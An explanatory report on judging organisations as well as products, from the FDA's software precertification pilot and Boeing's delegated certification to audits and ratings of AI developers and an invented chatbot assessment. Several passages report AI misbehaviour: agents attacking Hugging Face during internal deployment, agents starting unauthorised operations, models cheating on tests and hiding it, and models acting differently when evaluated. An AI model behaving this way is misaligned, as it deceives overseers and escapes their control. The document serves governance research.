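A companion document, also called *Software Precertification Program* (2019), describes two comparisons that the FDA planned to make with its usual process. For the retrospective test, staff took applications that the agency had already reviewed, removed the parts that an appraisal was supposed to make unnecessary, and added a summary of an appraisal instead. Reviewers then judged whether they could still reach a decision.

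In mid-2019 the FDA reported that reviewers in its test generally found the kind of information in an appraisal summary sufficient. But the summary was a mock-up that staff had written from their visits to the pilot companies and from public comments, so the test could not show whether a real appraisal would have led reviewers to the right decision about a real product.

The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), was less encouraging. It concluded that reviewers should get either a brief statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without looking further, or a detailed report to study alongside the product. Medium-length summaries "prompted more questions than they answered", particularly for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. Lenz (2022) pointed out in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* that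 writing the detailed report might be as much work as writing the documents it replaced.

The prospective test used new applications. A company would have an appraisal and submit a full application as usual. A separate team would see only a shortened application and the appraisal results, and could ask to see other parts if it found gaps. The FDA would then make its official decision from the full application.

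This design was better because it used real appraisals and gave each product both kinds of review. It still measured agreement with the FDA's usual judgement rather than harm to patients. The FDA also said that a high correlation between excellent organisations and excellent individual products would support the idea. Finding such a correlation would have required many more than nine companies, and they would have had to vary in quality.

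In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA reported that the withheld information reviewers needed varied, and that it was still investigating why. The documents linking a product's clinical evaluation to its intended use and performance were essential. The agency eventually decided that this approach was not the best way to test the scheme. Its final report gives no figure for how often the short and full reviews led to the same decision.

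### What the law prevented

Some of the pilot's problems were purely legal. US agencies need special approval before they collect the same information from ten or more people or companies, which is why the pilot had only nine participants. The FDA also had to limit any formal use of the scheme to De Novo, a route to market for new types of device, so few devices were available to test.

When the FDA authorises a device by this route, it sets conditions that later equivalent devices must also meet. So conditions it wrote for a pilot company would also have applied to competitors that had never joined. The agency also could not make participants hand over anything that existing law did not require, although they volunteered a lot.

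The FDA had warned in its Pre-Cert working model that it might need new legal powers. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had told the agency early on that it lacked those powers, and who felt vindicated. Throughout the pilot, every product still went through ordinary review.

### What the tests found about the idea

New powers would not have solved the other problems. The FDA collected more than 250 performance measures, many of which overlapped, because companies used different terms and calculations for similar things. One measure was the share of fixed defects that stayed fixed. Suppose two companies each fix 100 defects, and ten come back at each company. The company that reopens the original ten records scores 90%, while the one that logs them as new defects scores 100%. An assessor who compared the scores would prefer the second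 company, although the two differ only in how they record returning defects.

The FDA made this harder by not setting criteria before the first appraisals. It wanted to avoid restricting the design too early, but accepted that the results were too vague for regulatory decisions. It also struggled to find measures of whether products improved patients' health, although companies had plenty of data on use and technical performance.

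The agency learned from the appraisals to request figures showing that a process worked over time, which were more informative than the written procedure alone. Some companies could show only that they had followed their procedures, while others could identify a case in which the figures had led them to improve a product. Imsirovic wanted evidence much like the second group's from insurers with monitoring dashboards.

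The FDA found that information about a company's development processes could be useful across several of its products. But it was not yet ready to identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal could fully replace product review. It also concluded that appraisals could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices", which leaves open whether they could for some. Lenz took the finding to mean that moderate-risk devices still need review before sale, even when the company has passed an appraisal that goes beyond normal manufacturing standards.

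This result makes sense because even an excellent company can make a heart monitor that works badly for one group of patients, and only a study of the monitor would reveal the problem.

The FDA still supports a version of the idea. Its final report suggests that thorough appraisals could reduce the number of individual reviews, and that the remaining reviews could concentrate on clinical results, cybersecurity and anything else an appraisal cannot reveal. US law already lets companies sell some low-risk devices without prior review if they follow general rules, such as those on quality management. Silverman, who used to run the FDA's compliance work on devices, also argued in *Digital Health Precertification* for reviving the pilot with more support from Congress.

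### The same trade-off for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the general-purpose model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA, and manufacturers could refer to that information with permission. This would keep evidence about the model separate from evidence about the system, much as McDermid and colleagues' safety case does.

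*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an approach the FDA is considering, based on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests. Its maker would then check it on real patient data, with simulated patients, or by running it in the background at a working clinic. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

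That exchange would make the organisation more important, because a company's promise to monitor is of little use if it ignores the alerts. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far with it, since the agency has been reluctant to make similar exchanges before. The paper is not yet policy, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

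### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, still requires a review of a trusted company's product but lets the company's own staff do much of it. Since 2009, the FAA has allowed Boeing to select employees who check on the agency's behalf that Boeing's designs meet the rules.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

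An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. The panel believed that the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if the agency's technical staff had known all the details. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

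In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. A US House of Representatives committee found in its 2020 report that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, in which 39% of those who answered perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

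The employees knew things that the FAA needed to know, which is the main argument for delegation, but their careers depended on Boeing. Replacing them would be difficult because Boeing had about 1,500 people doing this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had only a few dozen staff. A committee appointed by the US Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and recommended improving it rather than ending it.

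Supporters of delegation can also point out that no passenger died in a US airline accident between February 2009 and April 2018, while the FAA delegated much of its certification work. Flying can evidently be very safe under delegation. But there was no comparable US industry without it, so the record cannot show whether less delegation would have made flying even safer.

The aircraft returned to service in the US from late 2020 with changes to its design and to pilot training. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly after one false reading. Pilots must also practise in a simulator.

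In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees at Boeing and other manufacturers who act on its behalf. Managers who interfere with those employees can face penalties. Congress also required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA took back the final check of each new 737 MAX in 2019, then began returning part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

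Congress also ordered a review by an expert panel of safety culture at companies with delegated powers. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's safety management system followed international and FAA frameworks. Boeing, like Ontario's hospitals with their checklists, had largely put the right procedures on paper, but the panel found that many employees did not understand their part in the system and that some doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

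### Approving the aircraft and the airline

Aviation regulators certify both the aircraft design and the airline that flies it. The design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets safety standards. The airline needs an operator certificate, for which the regulator examines its managers, manuals, training and maintenance. The airline also needs permission for each type of aircraft it flies. In the US, this can involve at least 50 hours of flights without paying passengers, so that inspectors can watch the airline operate the aircraft.

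The Indonesian crash involved weaknesses that each approval is meant to catch. Investigators found that the aircraft had a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor. The day before, another crew had met the same fault, switched off the motor that was moving the tail, and landed safely. Their report left out important symptoms, and the airline returned the aircraft to service with the fault still present.

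Better maintenance and reporting could have prevented that crash. But the airline's regulator could hardly have found the flaw in MCAS by examining the airline, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A second airline in another country had the same flaw in its aircraft. Certifying airlines can reduce the harm from a bad design, but each airline has to manage the risk separately, whereas a better design protects them all.

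The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar arrangement to self-driving vehicles. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must also have a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. That company must be reputable, adequately funded and competent to do the job, so approving the vehicle includes some assessment of an organisation.

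If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, as in a driverless taxi, the Act also provides for a licensed operator, which must oversee the journey and respond when something goes wrong.

| Approval | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type certificate | Software that relies on a single sensor | An airline that returns a faulty aircraft to service |
| Airline operator certificate | Poor maintenance, training or fault reporting | A hidden flaw in every aircraft of that type |
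| UK vehicle authorisation | Software that misreads temporary traffic lights | A control room with too few staff to help a stranded taxi |
| UK operator licence | Slow responses to breakdowns and emergencies | A driving error that remote staff have no time to correct |

The UK scheme has no safety record yet. Much of the detail depends on further regulations, and the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

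A company that runs its own driverless taxis could hold both approvals, like an AI developer that deploys its own model. Its control-room staff could report faults directly to the engineers who wrote the software. But the same managers would then control both the fault reports and the response to them, as managers did at Boeing, so the regulator would need its own access to the reports.

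## Audits and ratings of AI companies and deployers

Few people who assess AI companies can demand records the way an aviation regulator can demand an airline's maintenance records, so what they learn depends mostly on what each company lets them see. Some assessors read only what companies publish, while others have tested unreleased models and read internal documents. An auditor on a company's own staff could in principle see almost everything.

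### Grading nine companies

A panel of seven outside experts graded nine leading AI developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered the evidence for the grades, up to 3 June 2026, from company documents, news reports, published test results and a 35-question survey of the companies.

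The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six results.

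The domains count equally, so an indicator tends to matter more in a domain with fewer indicators. If the experts had weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would have counted for 1/24 of the overall score and each of the ten information-sharing indicators for 1/60.

Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

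### Scoring companies' promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It assessed only what the companies promise in these frameworks. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions about them. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

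Companies could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that the company's framework did not mention the subject. A company scored lower for saying that it "may consider" an action than for promising to take it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a lot without developing new practices. The gap between the best-practice score and the median was widest for governance, at 75% compared with 20%.

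| Company | FLI grade | FLI score (out of 4.3) | Answered FLI's survey | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | 21% |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No | No framework |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No | 16% |
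| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No framework |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | No framework |

### Practice or disclosure?

Stelling and colleagues measure what companies say they will do. Their method can't detect a badly designed process or a broken promise. For example, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report such results. The method would also give a low score to a careful company that published little.

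The FLI index includes more evidence of what companies do, such as benchmark results and a record of incidents. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but the experts marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. However, one of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered FLI's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Endorsing that statement is more a policy opinion than a safety practice.

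The five companies that answered the survey are also the five with the highest scores. If answering had nothing to do with the score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given the experts evidence of good practice that they would otherwise have missed. FLI acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

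Outsiders can't check how closely the experts agreed, because FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. An average of C could mean that everyone chose C or that half chose B and half chose D. The published comments show some disagreement. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some experts found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation.

Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores don't show how much independent raters would differ. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, and readers can check any of them. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%, so readers may want to check G42's scores first.

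The two rankings put the five companies that appear in both in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. But the rankings aren't independent, because FLI used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain. A third rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments than Google DeepMind's, but other ratings also count evidence such as safety research.

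Neither group reports a test of whether its scores predict incidents. As with safety climate surveys, there are too few developers for a reliable test. With nine developers, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

The comments in a rating can be more useful than the grades, as OpenAI's case shows. The index published in July 2026 ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but also advised it to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of afterwards. That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal deployment. Someone who read only the grade would have been wrongly reassured and would have missed a recommendation about roughly the right risk.

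### A safety case with only test results

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines a single document much more closely. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. They worked almost entirely from published material. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' tendency to look for confirmation.

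Google DeepMind's argument depends on tests of stealth and situational awareness, which includes knowing and using facts about oneself and one's surroundings. Gemini did badly on these tests. The reviewers considered this moderate evidence that it lacked the particular skills tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the broader abilities in real use. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests depended on whether the model recognised that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task.

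Google DeepMind could add more varied tests, but the reviewers argue that even excellent results would not be enough without evidence about the organisation. One reason is that developers keep updating models between major releases, and a result for one version is weak evidence about the next unless the company controls the changes and repeats the relevant tests. The reviewers cite CrowdStrike, whose faulty update to an established security product in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A company also has to show that its testing software works and that nothing has tampered with it.

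Staff competence matters because people choose the tests and interpret the results. In its paper, Google DeepMind warned that its figures for human performance "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and called some thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers would expect a company with proper checks on competence to catch such weaknesses before anyone relied on the results. On governance, no test of a model can show that managers will keep paying for human oversight or that anybody has the authority to veto a release.

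The point about version control is the strongest because it follows from what a test is. The points about governance and competence rely more on practice in other industries, where there is modest evidence that such measures prevent accidents. The reviewers also did not know what Google DeepMind does internally, so the company may have controls it left out of the paper. It was unclear whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or it was just a research exercise. The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually explicit and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field.

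### Four companies from the inside

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on much deeper access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test the most capable internal models they had between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

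METR assessed each company's internal use of AI, whether or not the company was about to release anything, and planned to do so again in late 2026. It grouped the evidence under means (what harm the AI agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). Means and motive mostly concern the model, while opportunity mostly concerns the organisation. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

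The companies could not veto the public report. METR describes this as an improvement on some of its earlier agreements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. But METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could publish. Readers learn about a redaction only if METR judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

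METR also let each company withdraw unannounced at any point before that company approved the use of its information. The public therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced this rule and some other decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

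The four participants also have the four highest scores in FLI's index, so METR's pilot provides no internal evidence about the companies that scored lowest in FLI's external assessment. The report also avoids comparing the participants, so a business choosing between the four would not learn which of them supervises its agents best.

The attack on Hugging Face four months later was broadly the kind of event that METR had warned about. This supports the method, though one event is only weak evidence of its reliability. METR has also publicly criticised a company that gave it access. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

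### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company to avoid abstraction errors, in which people judge the whole by one part. They describe four forms:

- **Portfolio blindness:** an auditor examines the company's best-behaved system and misses a riskier one.
- **Configuration drift:** the company relaxes a filter or adds a tool, and the audited system is no longer the one in use.
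- **Safe parts, unsafe whole:** a model refuses dangerous requests in a chat window but contributes to harm when other software links many of its actions together.
- **Boundary mismatch:** the public product is secure, but a thief can copy the model from a poorly protected research computer and run it without any safeguards.

Their proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how many of these errors an audit can rule out. The table gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be possible.

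| Level | Duration | What auditors have access to | What they could still miss | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, test logs, safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026, with investment |
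| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and major decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware | Not yet, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, hardware checks, and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Not yet, possibly late 2027 |

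At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and compare written policies with records of what staff did. Uber had a phone policy for its test drivers, but managers rarely watched the driver videos. An AAL-2 audit should find this sort of mismatch if the auditors choose to look at the videos.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

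They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's study of four companies is harder to classify because its assessment window lasted only a month, but it covered how each company used and monitored AI internally, which is broader than an AAL-1 audit of one system.

The levels describe how thoroughly auditors investigate, not how often their conclusions are right. Measuring their accuracy would require many audits, followed by enough failures to show which companies the auditors had misjudged.

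### Auditors inside the company

Many large organisations employ internal auditors, who check controls and report to the board, not to the managers whose work they check. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how AI developers could do the same. Few developers have promised to do so, and seven of the 12 frameworks in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored 0% for internal audit.

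Internal auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) or the company's governance (such as who can block a release). Gomez and colleagues think model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. But they expect these audits to cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date the fastest, as people find new ways round a model's safeguards. They expect governance audits to have the fewest of these drawbacks, with system audits in between.

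These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and governance may change faster than they suggest. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development when danger approaches. An auditor who had approved one of those pledges would have had to review it again after the company changed it.

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team of a chief audit executive on the company's staff and outside specialists whom the executive brings in. Only a few people would then need to see the most sensitive information, and the specialists would add some independence. The paper cites an estimate that a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days, which is too often for an annual audit. A company could instead review its governance once a year and audit each new model before release.

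Internal auditors can ask questions before outsiders know there is anything to ask about. Before July 2026, an internal auditor at OpenAI could have asked the on-call staff who had the authority to stop a dangerous test. The company was still working that out after the attack on Hugging Face. But internal auditors depend on the company for their careers, as did the Boeing employees who checked designs for the aviation regulator. Reporting to the board protects auditors from the managers they criticise, but it doesn't help if the board wants a fast release. The public might also never see their findings.

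### A prototype for ordinary deployers

An insurer is unlikely to spend $300,000 auditing one chatbot. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler assessment that outside experts could use at many kinds of organisation. The researchers are at Carnegie Mellon University, and their funders include a research centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could profit from selling such assessments.

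The assessor first identifies individuals in six roles: the leaders who wanted the system, its designers, its developers, the staff who put it into service, the people who use its output, and the people it affects. A responsibility matrix shows how far each role should be involved at each stage, from deciding whether AI is worthwhile to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews people in each role and collects evidence such as data, code and test results.

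Next, the assessor fills in a maturity matrix, which grades both the process people followed and the outcome for each topic as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. One topic is whether the system suits the organisation's existing work. The process is Lagging if the team never considered how people do the job today, and the outcome is Lagging if the old way was better.

The final report recommends improvements and gives one of four verdicts: the assessor had too little access to judge, the system falls below basic expectations, it meets them but falls short of best practice, or it meets best practice.

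The researchers tried the method on two systems. The first was a tool for labelling business documents at a private company with more than 1,000 employees. Interviews with four employees revealed that leaders had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that the company was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. The team had not properly consulted the people who were supposed to use it. One designer said they were "building something that no one was asking for". The tool did badly in testing and was never deployed.

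The second was a system, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people. One user wanted to know how the model's decisions affected people later, but had no way to find out. Three different teams had worked on the system in turn, so some knowledge had been lost.

No test of the document tool's model could have revealed that its intended users didn't want it. But the trials are weak evidence that the assessment works. Kim and colleagues collected no data on outcomes in either trial, so they tested only the process half of their method. They used the first trial to help design the maturity matrix, and already knew that the company had abandoned the tool. In the housing trial, they interviewed nobody from the communities that the system would affect. They call their results exploratory, and say that they rely on the widely accepted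 premise that good processes lead to good outcomes but don't try to prove it.

Six experts also gave their opinions of the method. Most found it sound, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. Another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and three suggested changes to it for companies that buy a model from someone else, as the insurer does.

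### Assessing the insurer's chatbot

At the insurer, the leader is the manager who signed the contract. A product manager designed the service, OpenAI developed the model, and the insurer's IT staff supplied the policy documents and put the chatbot into service. Customers have two roles, as users of the chatbot and as the people harmed by its mistakes. If nobody at the insurer can name the person responsible for monitoring, the assessor can already report that as a finding.

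The assessor could then separately ask the manager, the IT staff and a call-centre worker what happens when a customer reports a wrong answer about flood cover. If they give three different answers, the written procedure probably isn't working. The assessor would also collect the contract, the chatbot's instructions, the policy documents with their dates, a sample of conversations and the alert log.

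Part of the maturity matrix might look like this, with invented results:

| Topic | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a chatbot | Basic: the insurer compared the chatbot's cost with the call centre's, but not its accuracy | Lagging: call-centre staff give more accurate answers about flood cover |
| Testing | Intermediate: staff tried 500 questions before launch | Basic: 3% of answers were wrong, mostly about flood cover |
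| Monitoring | Intermediate: staff read 50 conversations a day and record any problems | Lagging: staff missed eight of ten wrong answers that the assessor planted |

The outcomes show that this insurer's monitoring hardly works and that customers with questions about flood cover would do better to phone. The insurer looks competent if judged only on its process. The assessor might recommend sending flood cover questions to the call centre, then test the monitoring again later by planting more errors.

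Kim and colleagues designed the matrix to weight its topics equally. But for the insurer, having nobody who can switch off the chatbot at night is worse than keeping poor records of a design meeting. The assessor should report such a serious problem separately, so that good grades on other topics don't hide it.

The assessor probably couldn't see OpenAI's training data or code. If the assessor therefore judged access inadequate, almost every company that buys its AI would get the same verdict, and the verdict wouldn't help tell them apart. The assessor could more usefully grade the insurer's own work, list what OpenAI did not provide, and use an independent audit of the model if one exists.

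### Performing for the auditor

Kim and colleagues worry that a company may do things properly only while an assessor is watching. They suggest researching whether publishing assessment reports would make companies more accountable. But publication would also give companies more to gain from looking good during an assessment, so it matters how the assessor collects the evidence.

Suppose the insurer's staff ignored 20 of the past year's 200 alerts. If the assessor picks 20 alerts at random, there is an 89% chance that at least one was ignored. An insurer that picks the 20 itself can leave out all the ignored ones. Brundage and colleagues mention regular unannounced inspections only at AAL-4, but an assessor could choose a random sample or plant a wrong answer at any level.

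In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Krywko reports several objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. He says auditors mainly need access to people, whom companies would presumably also find harder to prepare for an audit than documents.

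A model may also behave differently for an auditor. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that leading models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked for an AI company, although the effects were small on average.

### Who the auditor depends on

Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient, because a company might not rehire them after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. A separate body would also supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

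Changing who pays auditors would not remove all the pressure on them, because they also depend on companies for access. METR made concessions to keep good relationships with the companies, since it could not have tested the models without their cooperation. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less need to make such concessions.

Working inside a company could also make an auditor less critical. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating auditors might help, but each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

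Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the published findings, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Brundage and colleagues' design for AAL-3 partly addresses this problem. An oversight body would receive the full report, could inspect the audit itself, and could tell the public whether the redactions had changed the report's message.

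### When findings expire

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case appeared in April 2026, ten months after the company published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stelling and colleagues scored a framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Companies may still learn from both studies how to write better documents, but a customer could not safely treat either study as a description of current practice.

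Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when an assumption no longer holds. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, conduct another review after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between.

A finding about the accuracy of the insurer's chatbot would go out of date when OpenAI changed the model or the insurer changed its policy documents. A finding about how quickly staff deal with complaints might still hold after both changes, but would go out of date if the insurer halved its complaints team.

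## Laws and standards that judge the organisation

Companies usually change more slowly than the models they train, so a law about companies may stay up to date longer than a law about models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this argument about the most advanced AI, often called frontier AI, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. They want the law to cover the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of particular models or uses, and call this entity-based regulation.

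### The case for regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. Once a drug has left the factory, little that the company does can make it more dangerous, so regulators mostly assess one drug at a time. A failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Frontier AI is more like banking in this respect. Hundreds of millions of people might use one system while attackers keep finding new ways to trick it, so the developer has to keep monitoring it.

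Some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A spy could steal a developer's new training method. An unvetted employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage. A law about the properties of models would miss all of these dangers. It might also miss a group of small models that are more dangerous together than any one of them is alone.

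Ball and Ramakrishnan are just as critical of laws about uses. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advert.

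They add that users can do little about flaws that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive. AISI's tests support this, since most of the models that cheated did not admit it. But the argument is weaker when the harm depends on the user's own work. For example, OpenAI cannot know that the insurer's policy documents are two years out of date.

### Which companies would the law cover?

Many proposals to regulate models rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it spends more computing time on each question. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

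Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute used to generate training data, or the compute used in a training run that crashed and had to restart. Two states could answer differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just under the limit. A law could instead apply to models with dangerous properties, but companies would then have a good reason not to look for those properties, because finding one would subject them to regulation.

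Their own sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on relevant research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. Four invented companies show how much the choice of threshold matters:

| Company | EU: over 10²⁵ operations | California and New York: over 10²⁶ operations | Stricter state duties: revenue also over $500 million | Ball and Ramakrishnan: research spending over $1 billion |
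|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion revenue, $10 billion research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $100 million revenue, $600 million research | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maker of small models: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $2 billion revenue, $3 billion research | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Insurer: trains no models, $5 billion revenue | No | No | No | No |

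A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to disregard such arrangements, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

The start-up is a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. They suggest making society more resilient, partly by using frontier models for defence. When California's legislators passed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, they also noted that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

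The insurer meets none of the thresholds. This is a limit of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal rather than an oversight, because they leave room for other laws on particular uses. But someone still has to make sure that the insurer can notice when the chatbot gives wrong answers about flood cover, and can switch it off.

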